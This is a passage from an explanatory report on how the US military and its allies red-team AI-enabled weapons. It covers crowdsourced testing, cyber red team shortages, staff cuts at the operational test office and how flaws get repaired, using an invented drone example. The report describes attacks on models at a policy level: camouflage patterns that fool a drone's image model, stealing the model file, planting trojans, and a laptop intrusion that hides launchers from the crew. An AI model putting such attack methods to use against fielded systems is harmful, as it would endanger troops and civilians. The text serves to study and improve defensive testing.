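A crowd's main advantage is variety. Suppose each participant has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 200 people finds it is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent

Five people, each with the same chance of finding the flaw, would together find it only about 10 percent of the time. But if finding the flaw takes specialist skill, five professionals might each have a 50 percent chance, and together they would find it 97 percent of the time. A crowd without that skill might never find it. The army could reasonably ask 200 supply clerks to look for bad advice from the assistant, but not to look for a trojan in its parameters.

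A tester's skill also depends on the subject. A nurse will probably recognize an unsafe drug dose that a cyber specialist might miss. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend teams that combine technical staff with policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the system's field. They also criticize AI red-teaming for concentrating on faults in models and neglecting the people and equipment around them. The medical pilot was open to this criticism because its fictional cases couldn't show whether a tired doctor in a real clinic would catch a bad summary.

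In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue for public exercises on the grounds that developers' own teams are often too uniform and tend to look for harms the developers have already defined. In 2024, 457 people enrolled in an exercise with NIST that was open to any adult living in the United States. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel planner make factual errors, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organizers then drew on the 30 best performers for an exercise attacking office software at a security conference. Selecting the best performers from a crowd gives up some variety for more skill.

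Several of the paper's contributors worked for Humane Intelligence, which ran these exercises and the Pentagon's medical pilot, so they had an interest in the method's success. Comparing a crowd with a professional team on the same model would provide better evidence, but the paper doesn't do this. It does report that a similar exercise in Singapore, covering nine countries and languages, produced useful data for building benchmarks, so the Pentagon's plan to turn findings into test cases was reasonable.

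Crowdsourced testing can cost more than it appears to. A bounty pays only for valid findings, and the medical pilot relied on volunteers, but someone still has to read every report. At two hours each, 1,000 reports would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. A professional team costs more to hire but should submit fewer worthless reports. Fixing the problems also costs money. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes.

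Participants in crowdsourced exercises can resemble a system's future users, but they don't imitate a particular enemy. Military clinicians testing a medical chatbot ask much the same questions as its future users would, but nobody has matched their skills or tools to intelligence about an adversary. Participants also usually have to stop under bounty rules once they have demonstrated a flaw. A professional red team can, with permission, go further and show whether the unit's defenders notice the attack and recover from it.

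### Why classified weapons mostly stay outside

According to Cyber Security News, the disclosure program covers the department's publicly accessible systems. The Cyber Crime Center includes weapons systems among the things the program helps protect, but outsiders can report flaws only in systems they can reach. For the hypothetical drone, that might include a flaw in a public website that supports it. If the ground station sat on a closed network, outsiders could not reach it or the onboard model.

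Opening a classified weapon to a crowd would require giving many people security clearances, equipment and a secure place to work. Any participant could leak the design, or sell a flaw before the army fixed it. An enemy could also enroll and learn from the findings the organizers accepted. The army could limit participation to soldiers and contractors who already hold clearances, much as the medical pilot drew on military health staff. The crowd would then be smaller and less varied, which would remove much of the reason for using one.

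The army could also give the public a stand-in for the real system, as the 2024 bounty did with an open-source chatbot and invented military tasks. Participants might try to fool a publicly available image detector by disguising civilian trucks. The army's own red team could then test the best disguises on the real drone at a closed range. A disguise that fools the public detector may fail against the drone, so the contest would produce ideas for tests but would not measure the drone's robustness. The contest could also help an enemy, whose engineers could enter it or read the winners' blog posts.

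## Who performs these tests in the United States and allied countries?

The public can rarely get access to classified weapons, so professionals with security clearances do most adversarial testing. They work for the armed services, intelligence agencies, research centers and companies. The Pentagon's operational test office wants more cyber red teams, and it wants cyber testers to know more about attacks that use or target AI.

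### Who pays and who gets the results

Four groups might attack the invented drone, at different stages and for different customers:

| Tester | Who pays | Who starts the test | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone company's own testers | The company, or the army through the contract | The company or the program manager | The company and the government staff who observe |
| Government developmental testers | The drone program | The program manager and the test team | The program manager, officials who authorize network connections, and planners of operational tests |
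| An operational test agency, with a certified cyber red team | The drone program | The agency, under a plan that the operational test office must approve if it oversees the program | The program, army leaders and the operational test office, which reports to Congress |
| A red team in a military exercise | The operational test office | The office, under a standing order from Congress | The command that held the exercise, and the owners of any flawed systems |

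The Pentagon's developmental test office, Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessments (DTE&A), wants programs to use government cyber results in all the ways listed in the second row. It also sponsors a working group in which testers from across the services meet online every month and in person twice a year.

The ACV-30, a Marine Corps amphibious combat vehicle, is an example of how operational testers divide the work. The Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity ran a cooperative cyber assessment of the vehicle in June 2024 and an adversarial one in May 2025. DOT&E then prepared its own classified evaluation from the data.

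The exercises in the last row test systems already in use. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that the office paid for red teams to attack nine major US commands and four services in fiscal 2023. Each assessment ended in a classified report. The office also draws on expert hackers from certified red teams, government laboratories, universities and companies, and they helped with cyber tests of the F-35 fighter that year. Contractors can therefore help attack a weapon that another company built.

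### The Army's team for attacking AI

The Army Acquisition Red Team is developing capabilities, called Threat Counter Artificial Intelligence, for testing AI from the Army and the wider Defense Department against realistic threats. According to HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a summary of an Army budget line, the team also imitates enemy hackers in long operations for the major commands and assesses the Army's research environments. The team could therefore examine a model like the drone's while the model was still in a laboratory.

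The Army requested $10.1 million for the whole budget line in fiscal 2025, up from $6.0 million the year before. HigherGov attributes the increase particularly to the red team's work, but the line also pays for finding and repairing cyber flaws in weapons. Even if the entire increase went to the red team, the work on AI would have been only part of it. The Army forecast that the line would fall to $6.4 million in fiscal 2026. These were plans from March 2024, and the Army may have changed them since.

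Testers can get stand-ins for enemy equipment from the Threat Systems Management Office, the Army's supplier of simulated threats. It has briefed DOT&E on what it has available, to help DOT&E choose surrogates when reviewing test designs.

### The offices that guide AI testing

The CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, is mainly responsible for AI policy across the department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, explains that the CDAO provides guidance on Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, while the services and agencies carry out that guidance. The Army's drone program would therefore normally have to arrange test attacks on its own model.

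The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was meant to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the GAO findings. A 2023 memo authorized these posts, which are a small part of the CDAO. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the same figure for "the Pentagon office tapped in 2022" to oversee responsible AI, which a reader could take to mean the whole CDAO. The ten posts included an AI ethicist, so the seven vacancies were not necessarily all for people who would attack models.

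The vacancies may still weaken testing, because programs rely on the CDAO for methods and advice. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was restructuring. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the wider CDAO had also lost many senior leaders and technical employees during 2025. The department's Responsible AI council, where the services compare their work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny notes that Air Force officials had trouble learning what other parts of the department were doing during that time. If the Army had found a good way to test a drone's model, the Air Force might have had to work it out again.

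The NSA certifies cyber red teams, and in 2023 it set up an AI Security Center to publish advice on protecting AI systems. Such advice can help the drone's testers choose attacks, but it doesn't require the program to run them. The NSA's certification covers cyber skills, and AI red teams still had no equivalent certification in 2025.

Research centers develop many of the methods. The Software Engineering Institute, which the Department of Defense sponsors, helped run the TrojAI tests. Centers of its kind work mainly for a government sponsor and generally may not compete with companies for contracts, so the institute has less reason than a defense contractor to test a product leniently. It still depends on its sponsor for money and access.

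### Incentives and access

The company's red team knows the most about the drone. It can question the engineers who trained the model, inspect every training image and start work before the army receives anything. But the company loses money if a bad result delays the sale, and it may decide which findings to share with the army unless the contract requires full disclosure.

A team that works for the program manager can get much of the same access through the contract. The manager wants flaws found early, but has much less reason to want one found a month before the production decision. An outside team has no delivery date to meet, but it depends on other people for passwords, equipment and technical help.

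That dependence can ruin a test. In February 2025, Air Force testers examined software at an air operations center, where commanders plan and direct air campaigns. They could not collect usable data on a newer version, Block 20, that was also installed there. DOT&E blamed operational constraints, decisions by system administrators and inadequate support from the program office. It had reported the same problem at another test in fiscal 2024. In three successive annual reports, DOT&E had also recommended a cyber assessment of Block 20's software supply chain, but the Air Force did not carry one out in fiscal 2025.

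Companies can also block outside testers. In fiscal 2023 the department could not independently assess the commercial clouds that hold its classified data, because it had too little access to the companies' equipment. DOT&E noted that the department's main cloud contracts already required such assessments. A contractual right may therefore not be enough. Similar problems are likely with AI, since the Air Force told GAO that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of companies' proprietary models.

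Sometimes an outside evaluator relies on work by insiders. For two software upgrades to the AIM-120D air-to-air missile, DOT&E planned to judge resistance to cyberattack from a "cyber self-assessment" in August 2025, a later tabletop exercise, earlier test results and a review of current threats. This saves scarce red-team time and may be reasonable for an upgrade to a missile that testers know well. For a new drone with a new AI model, the army would have far less past evidence to check the insiders' conclusions against.

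The army could reduce these problems by using all three teams and giving the outside team the other two teams' complete reports. The outsiders would then not waste time rediscovering known flaws. They should also retry some attacks that the insiders reported as failures, since a company may have tried them only halfheartedly.

### Too few red teams

The same red teams serve weapon programs and military exercises, and demand from both has been growing. In fiscal 2023 DOT&E called the teams understaffed and under-resourced. They had lost many experienced members over several years, partly because private companies paid more. The office expected rebuilding the teams to take many years.

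In one operation that year, three red teams spent about six months attacking networks at two major commands, which let them move slowly and quietly, as a skilled enemy would. If all three worked on it full time, they could instead have carried out 39 two-week attacks on weapons, not counting preparation and travel. The long operation probably imitated a patient enemy more realistically, but it left the teams less time for programs waiting for a test.

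Two years later, the shortage remained. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E asked for more cyber red teams, more of the teams that assess their attacks, and more trained operational testers. It also wanted cyber testers with additional expertise in four areas:

- cloud systems
- networks that use unusual protocols
- systems that exchange vital data by radio
- the use of AI and machine learning in cyberattack and defense

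The office planned to study gaps in the test workforce after recent cuts, which have also hit its own staff.

Congress had already tried to deal with the shortage. Section 1507 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 gave the job to four officials: the Pentagon's principal cyber adviser, its chief information officer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and the head of US Cyber Command. They had 90 days to review how far the department had carried out recommendations from an assessment that Congress had required in the fiscal 2020 act. They then had to send Congress's defense committees a plan for meeting present and future demand. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 1507*, the plan had to cover:

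- the money the red teams needed
- staff, equipment and access to information, including what the teams would need to imitate enemies that use AI
- updated standards, common to all the services, for training, staffing and equipping the teams

The act became law in December 2023, so the plan was due in June 2024. DOT&E lists the "review and plan" among the tasks it completed in fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. If the entry refers to the original plan rather than a later update, the plan was at least three months late. The entry includes no findings, budget or number of new red teams, so it is evidence that the office finished a task for Congress, but not that the shortage eased.

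The Pentagon issued new rules in this period, which Edwards (2024) reported in *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams* in May 2024, a month before the plan was due. Clear authority can save a team from arguing about which networks it may enter, but it doesn't provide more people. Section 1507 requires the Director to report every year until 2031 on what the red teams still lack.

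In fiscal 2025 the operational test office also completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

### Should cyber red teams take over attacks on AI?

The department could train its cyber red teams to attack models, or build separate teams of AI specialists. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming should develop as a branch of cyber red-teaming. Both lead authors work at the Software Engineering Institute.

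Their main reason is that an attacker uses whatever works. An enemy might steal the drone's model to design paint that better hides its own launchers from the drone. A cyber team that stops after stealing the file hasn't tested what an enemy could do with it, and an AI team that is given the file at the start can't say how hard it would be to steal. DARPA's SABER program combines the two skills for much the same reason.

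The paper also draws on a review of 99 publications about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber publications described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI publications did, but none reported agreeing on rules and goals beforehand, scanning the system for weaknesses or breaking in through ordinary software. Cyber teams already have methods for these steps, and the teams have adapted before, to the internet and cloud services. Sinha and colleagues expect that extending these methods to AI will be faster and cheaper than developing new ones.

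The review covers published work, but military red teams keep much of theirs secret. The operational test office developed attacks on AI in fiscal 2023 and was arranging to get models from the CDAO so that cyber red teams could practice on them. The two fields may therefore be less separate inside the Pentagon than in the literature.

Supporters of separate teams reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software. Some want separate centers for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties with their own rules. They also worry that adopting cybersecurity practices will impose the wrong structure on a field still changing quickly. For example, cyber teams are used to flaws that engineers can fix with a small code change, but a model may remain vulnerable to new paint patterns however often the company retrains it.

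Sinha and colleagues accept that many flaws in AI have no known fix, but point out that cybersecurity teams already manage such flaws. Spectre, a weakness in modern processors, has no general fix, so companies block particular attacks and add other protections. The paper recommends recording an unfixable AI weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate vulnerability. For the drone, "misled by paint" would be the class, and pattern A against the current model would be one vulnerability within it.

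The shortage of red teams is a stronger objection to a merger. If every attack on a model needed a certified cyber team, the drone program might wait months for people whose main skill it didn't yet need. Two specialists can search for a paint pattern on an isolated computer without entering a defense network. They could start early, then join the cyber red team for the final attack. This fits fairly well with the paper's proposal, which would accept either a cyber team with added AI experts or an AI team with added cyber experts.

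### Allied countries

Allied governments buy most of their weapons themselves and set their own rules for testing them. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It makes named senior officers responsible for how their parts of the ministry use AI. The ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory studies how to attack and protect models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests commercial language models by attacking them, but it belongs to a civilian department and does not approve weapons.

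Australia also has a defense research organization, the Defence Science and Technology Group. In April 2024, Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, joined the NSA's AI Security Center and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand in publishing advice on deploying AI securely. NATO's Communications and Information Agency buys and runs shared networks for the alliance, while member countries are responsible for testing most of the aircraft, ships and drones they contribute. These arrangements show who is responsible, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone runs adversarial tests on a military model before fielding it.

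Allies can share some of the testing. The US Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) manages an international program that lets countries use one another's test ranges and resources under formal agreements. DOT&E also reported that it included more allies and partners in its cyber assessments of exercises in fiscal 2023.

Canada has gone further by helping the United States develop a system. The Royal Canadian Air Force worked on Cloud-Based Command and Control, software that combines air defense data and suggests decisions, for four US air defense sectors and one Canadian sector. DOT&E reports that a US Air Force test agency assessed the software in September 2025 to help NORAD, the two countries' joint air defense command, decide whether to accept it. Canada could then rely on a test of software it had helped to develop. By contrast, if the British Army bought the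 finished drone from an American company, it would need its own contract to guarantee access to the model. Otherwise, its testers might have to attack the drone with less information than the US Army's red team had.

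## How often and how early does adversarial testing happen?

Searches in late 2026 found no public count of how many US military systems had their AI models attacked by testers before fielding. To produce one, the Department of Defense would need a list of the AI-enabled systems it has fielded, with the date each was fielded and the date and type of every test attack on its model. Parts of such a list may exist in secret. The operational test office's report to the Senate on whether AI systems can survive attack could contain some of it, but the searches found no public copy of the report.

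The indirect evidence is mostly about weapons in general, and mostly about cyberattacks. It can show whether the department tends to finish such tests before fielding and has enough people to check them, but not how often anyone has tried to fool a model. Cyber tests have older rules and certified teams, though, so if programs often run them late, they probably do no better at testing models against attacks.

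In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force tested AI largely with improvised methods, and that the lack of formal guidance made this testing hard for the committee to evaluate. According to Inside Defense, the operational test office reported the same year that no test range was ready to test AI or fully autonomous systems realistically, so testers were turning to portable kits. Both findings predate the December 2024 manual that requires attacks on models, and practice may have improved since.

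### What the fiscal 2025 results cover

In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged the quality of testing in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The pattern was much the same in the previous nine years. "Adequate" means that testers collected enough realistic evidence to judge the system, so a system can perform badly in adequate testing.

DOT&E listed several causes for the ten shortfalls but did not say how many evaluations each one affected. The cause most relevant to timing was a lack of operational testing before early fielding. Another was that testers examined a different version from the one troops received, which could easily happen with a model that the company retrains every few months. Poor simulations, too little data and unrealistic test ranges also contributed.

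The office's list of test limitations includes networks and subsystems that were off limits to cyber testers. In the invented attack on the drone, the red team reached the ground station through the base's office network. If the rules had closed that network to the team, the attack would have ended at the first step, and the drone would have looked safer than it was. A test under such a rule covers only the routes left open, though a base may have good reasons for the rule, since people need the network for real work.

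Some gaps appear before testing begins. DOT&E often approved test plans with conditions. One common reason was that the survivability plan didn't cover all the connected systems or all the relevant non-physical threats, such as jamming. For the drone, the plan might include attacks on the aircraft but not on the ground station.

Early tests also sometimes provide too little data to fully judge a system's effectiveness, suitability or survivability. This was true for 10 of the office's 28 reports on individual systems. The office had results only from early fielding and early operational tests, so it could describe only the system's progress. Early tests are still useful, but someone has to complete the evaluation later.

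### Six survivable systems out of 12

DOT&E also reports how many systems passed each kind of judgment. Its totals exclude the systems it could not assess or did not plan to assess.

| Judgment | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Of the other six systems in the last row, four were not survivable and two were partly survivable, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. Twelve systems are too few to establish that the rise from 30 to 50 percent means weapons have become harder to hack. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of a good verdict, six or more of the 12 would get one by chance in about one year in eight.

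The choice of systems is a bigger problem than luck. DOT&E doesn't pick them at random, and a different mix is ready for a report each year. A year with several upgrades to well-protected aircraft could look better than a year with a lot of new software, even if no program had improved. Sixteen of the 28 reports also gave no verdict on survivability, because there was too little data or the question was outside the report's scope. The share of survivable systems across all 28 could therefore be anywhere from 21 percent, if none of those 16 was survivable, to 79 percent, if all of them were.

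A favorable verdict also applies only to the threats that testers used. DOT&E notes that cyberattack is still the most common non-physical threat in its tests, ahead of electronic attack and chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The drone might therefore pass without being tested against a painted launcher.

### Software in use before a full test

US Cyber Command's Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture is a planned set of connected software for attacking and defending networks. It includes a data platform, command software, a training environment and the infrastructure for carrying out operations. According to DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2024 or 2025, while the services kept fielding parts of it "with insufficient testing."

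Testers did attack individual parts of the architecture. The operations infrastructure went through several tests of its resistance to cyberattack, and the training environment had both cyber and regular operational tests. Such tests can find a weak password in one part but miss a route between parts. For example, an intruder might enter through the training environment and use a shared account to reach the command software. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether Cyber Command could continue its missions while an enemy attacked the architecture.

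DOT&E said the services' operational test agencies could not keep up with programs that constantly release new software versions. The same could happen with the drone. Its test plan gives specialists six weeks to design paint patterns and then a week at the range. If the company delivered a new model every three months, fully testing each one would occupy the team for more than half the year.

Cyber Command has taken some steps to close the gap. It has a lead test agency for the architecture, and DOT&E approved a test strategy in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. But DOT&E has now recommended in three successive annual reports that operational tests follow a regular schedule.

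### When programs run their cyber tests

Before about 2014, some program offices avoided cyber tests altogether, arguing that testers should not evaluate their systems because the systems had no cyber requirements. This finding comes from GAO's 2018 review of weapons cybersecurity, as described by the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2018). GAO concluded that the department probably had an entire generation of weapons whose designers had paid too little attention to cyberattack.

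By 2018 testers were routinely finding flaws that could stop a mission, but often late, during operational testing. The security news site HSToday reported that testers with fairly simple tools took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Program officials told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and they discounted some test results as unrealistic. GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because some programs had not had any cyber test and the tests did not cover the full range of threats.

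GAO's follow-up report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found that the programs it examined had carried out or planned more cyber tests during development than earlier programs had. But three of the five programs had signed contracts with no cyber requirements, so a company could still argue that its contract didn't require cybersecurity. The Army issued guidance on the problem in March 2022. In May 2026 the Navy said it expected to finish guidance for itself and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal 2028, about seven and a half years after GAO recommended it.

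GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives the most recent figures on timing. It covers 104 of the department's most expensive programs and is based partly on a questionnaire of program offices. Fewer major programs were completing cyber assessments before key program events than a year earlier. Among middle-tier programs, which use the faster route for prototyping and fielding, only 4 of 19 had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended assessments before moving to another route, compared with 3 of 12 the year before.

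GAO describes the middle-tier result as a lower percentage, at 21 percent compared with 25. One more program would have reversed that difference, so the finding that the share was low in both years is stronger. Several programs told GAO that they had done, or planned to do, other cyber tests later than recommended. GAO measured their timing against guidance from 2020, which the department has since replaced.

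GAO judged whether cyber tests were late by comparing their dates with program events, such as design reviews, rather than with fielding. A program whose tests were late by this standard could still finish them before anyone used the weapon. But testing can also come too late for the troops, as with the KC-46A tanker, which commanders approved for deployment before its adversarial assessments.

The department's rules may contribute to the delays. In December 2025, GAO found that the department's policies for major and middle-tier programs largely omitted early tester involvement and repeated rounds of testing. The policies for software and urgent purchases covered these practices somewhat better.

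### Fewer people to check the testing

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop any work that the law didn't require and to cut its civilian staff. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions," and estimated the savings at $300 million a year. The order cut the office from 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number later rose to 45.

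GAO's June 2026 review of the office shows an uneven recovery in authorized positions. The Cyber Assessment Program, which sends red teams to attack major commands during exercises, fell from 10 positions to 5 and was back to 9 by January 2026. The group that oversees land warfare programs fell from 19 to 4 and had recovered only to 5. The office may therefore have kept more of its ability to examine networks already in use than its ability to examine a new Army vehicle before fielding.

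The office also oversees fewer programs. The number was between 237 and 266 in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. The number of programs per authorized civilian position still rose from about two to nearly four. This is a rough measure of workload because it leaves out military staff and counts administrators as well as the specialists who assess weapons.

Not all 92 departures from the list meant less testing. Some programs had finished their tests, ended or merged, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some others. Some programs lost only part of their oversight. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* objects that the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new XM7 rifle, though it kept the rifle on the list for live-fire testing. The Army can still test a weapon that leaves the list, but the Director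 no longer has to approve the test plan, so nobody outside the Army may notice if the plan omits a red team.

The specialists who remained told GAO they had more programs to assess, programs in fields they didn't know well, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would get weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls." A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Cuts in secure workspace made classified work harder, which matters for adversarial testing because so many cyber findings are classified.

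Military Times (2026) notes that GAO identified a risk rather than a confirmed case of a fielded weapon with a hidden flaw. The warning also came from people whose own office had lost most of its staff. But they are best placed to know what they no longer have time to read, and GAO would struggle to find a flaw that nobody documented.

The cuts probably explain little of the fiscal 2025 test results, because that year ended only four months after the order. Their effect on test plans and reports should be easier to see in the fiscal 2026 figures. Congress told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganization affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the armed services committees asked which studies produced the $300 million estimate.

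### Programs on the middle tier

Middle-tier programs get the least outside scrutiny. As of February 2026, 15 of about 110 were on the operational test office's oversight list, according to Military Times, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to monitor more of them. The law doesn't explicitly give the office authority over these programs, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

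The office's specialists worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires elsewhere. GAO did not report any case of a service doing so. A program manager might instead choose the middle tier to get a drone to the troops sooner. The services may also have run good tests of their own on the 95 or so programs outside the list.

Some middle-tier programs had little to test. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and that some were finishing without producing anything troops could use. Skipping a red-team test matters less for such a prototype than for a drone about to go to war. A useful count would therefore include only the middle-tier systems that troops received, and record when each first underwent independent red-team testing. GAO's figures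 don't separate these systems from the rest.

### The case for fielding faster

Hegseth accepts that faster purchases carry more risk. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, when he announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying. His argument has some merit, because major programs take so long to deliver that troops have to fight with older equipment while they wait. In the invented cyberattack, the drone's crew still reported 7 of 20 launchers, which an army with no drone might reasonably prefer to no reports at all.

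The argument works best when the army knows what it is accepting. A commander who has seen the red team make launchers disappear from the screen can order the crew to check the raw video. If the drone arrives before the test, the commander may assume the road is empty because the screen shows no launchers.

The department wants to adopt commercial AI models much faster than it adopts weapons. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January 2026 strategy that requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not in law. The board can't waive the operational test that the law requires for a major weapon. But the requirements to test models by attacking them come from a department manual, so the board could probably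 waive many of those.

Thirty days is a short time for adversarial testing. A program under oversight must already submit its final plan for a cyber test 30 days before the test. If it submitted that plan when a new model was released, it would reach the 30-day adoption deadline before the red team began testing. Testers could save time by preparing attacks in advance and running them as soon as the company released the model, but they could not design attacks specific to the new version until then.

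Kane and Chaudhry support the removal of old barriers but object that the department has not expanded its ability to evaluate AI to match. The May 2026 agreements raised the number of approved AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a similar increase in evaluation staff or facilities. A presidential memorandum the next month made the reliability and control of AI one of its four aims but didn't assign an office or funding to the work. They also note that Central Command had already used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Their article is a commentary rather than an audit, and it doesn't establish which attacks testers tried on any of these models.

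### Does combined testing keep an independent attacker?

Combined testing could allow earlier adversarial tests without slowing purchases. The National Academies explain that developmental and operational testing have traditionally been separate phases for aircraft. An aircraft that fails the second phase returns to the first. DOT&E wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between company, developmental and operational testing. Operational testers would join a program early, help write requirements that they can test, and collect useful data from the start. They would find cyber weaknesses when repairs cost much less.

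The attacker could become part of the team that wants the weapon to pass. The law largely keeps a company's employees out of a major program's operational tests, but they may run developmental tests, and a flight that combines the two might count as both. DOT&E also plans to use more data from the companies' own tests, in which the attacks may have been halfhearted.

Current rules still keep an independent attacker in the testing of major weapons, mainly through the Director's approval of test plans and the use of certified red teams. But DOT&E's outline of combined testing doesn't specify who would play the enemy, and many of the rules may change when the office overhauls test policy. Middle-tier programs outside the office's list already have fewer of these protections.

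The drone's program could pay for one trip to the range instead of two, and still keep the attacker independent, by dividing a combined test into two parts. In the first week, the company's engineers would help the red team look for weaknesses and could change settings as they went. In the second week, the engineers would leave the control room. The Army's operational test agency would choose the attacks, an ordinary crew would fly the mission, and the red team would give the agency its complete logs before the company saw them.

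Retraining a model partway through testing makes it harder to combine the results. Suppose the program plans 100 flights past the strongest paint pattern, and the company retrains the model after the first 50 to fix a problem. The last 50 flights then test a different model. If it misses the launcher on 11 of them, its miss rate is 22 percent, the same as the limit in the sample contract clause. But with only 50 flights, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 34 percent, compared with just under 30 percent for 22 misses in 100. To meet the original standard of evidence, the army would have to give the red team time to redesign the pattern, then fly another 50 times with the new model.

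## What happens to a flaw after the testers find it?

US rules don't oblige the army to repair every flaw that testers find. It can fix the drone, restrict how crews use it, or have a named official accept the risk and field the drone as it is. An audit of which option programs choose ended before it produced an answer. The remaining evidence includes cases of known flaws that nobody repaired.

### From the red team's report to a repair

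In the invented cyberattack, the red team reached the drone's ground station through a technician's laptop and deleted launchers from the crew's screen. Suppose the team got into the laptop with a password that all the technicians share. In its report, the team describes the route, the access it gained and the effect on the mission, and gives the flaw a severity score.

A score for one flaw can mislead, because attackers combine flaws. GAO cites NIST's term for this, vulnerability chaining, in which weaknesses that each pose a low or moderate risk add up to a serious attack. The shared password has only a middling score, but it was one step in an attack that hid most of the launchers from the crew. A useful rating therefore covers all the steps in an attack together.

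The testers enter the flaw in a deficiency database, where the program manager has to track it. If officials decide that a finding doesn't count as a deficiency, the Department of War manual on cyber testing still requires the program to record it in a system that supports decisions about network access.

The cyber working group recommends a repair, but the program manager decides what to do and provides the money and time. The decision goes into a plan of action and milestones, which lists each open flaw and how the program will deal with it. The drone's entry might look like this, with invented figures:

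| Item | Entry for the shared password |
|---|---|
| Flaw | All the technicians' laptops have the same password, which opens a route from the office network to the ground station |
| Severity | Medium technical score, high risk to the mission |
| Owner | The program's lead engineer for the ground station, by name |
| Repair | A separate login for each technician |
| Protection until then | Technicians keep the laptops off the office network |
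| Deadline and money | 60 days, $150,000 from the drone program |
| Proof of repair | The red team repeats the attack, then spends two days looking for another way in |

The program needs proof because repairs can fail, as nearly one in five did in the disclosure program for defense contractors. Repairs can also create new weaknesses. If the company replaces the shared password with a central login server, for example, the old attack stops working, but an intruder who takes over the server controls every technician's account. Testers must check each fix for new weaknesses, and the contract should require the company to supply test evidence that its repairs work.

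When a flaw cannot be repaired, testers identify the signs an attack leaves so that operators and defenders can recognize the attack. For the laptop, a sign might be a login when no technician is on duty.

### Who can stop the drone

Before the ground station connects to a defense network, it needs an authorization to operate from an authorizing official, the senior official who answers for the cyber risk. For every such decision, the program manager must supply all current cyber test results and the plan for repairing open flaws. The authorization sometimes has conditions. For example, the official could let the drone program connect for 60 days on condition that it replaces the shared password by then.

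An authorization doesn't prove that a system is secure, as Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, points out in *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. She adds that a system can also be secure without one. The authorizing official mainly judges cyber risk, so the drone could be approved while its model still missed most painted launchers.

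The program manager can refuse delivery and send the drone back to the company. The official in charge of the purchase decides whether the drone goes into full production, and the command that uses it can restrict its missions, as Air Mobility Command did when it approved the KC-46A tanker with limitations.

The operational test office can delay a major program by rejecting an inadequate test plan, but if the test results are bad, it can't order a repair, cancel an authorization or stop production. Its influence comes from telling senior officials and Congress what it found.

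A waiver excuses a program from a rule, such as a required test, so the army may never learn how serious a flaw is. An official who accepts a risk, by contrast, already knows about the flaw. For the largest programs on the developmental test oversight list, the under secretary for research and engineering approves exceptions to the cyber test manual. The Barrier Removal Board can waive some other test requirements for AI. To excuse the drone's company from the contract's limit on missed launchers, the army's contracting officer has to change the contract.

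### A new risk process that is only partly in place

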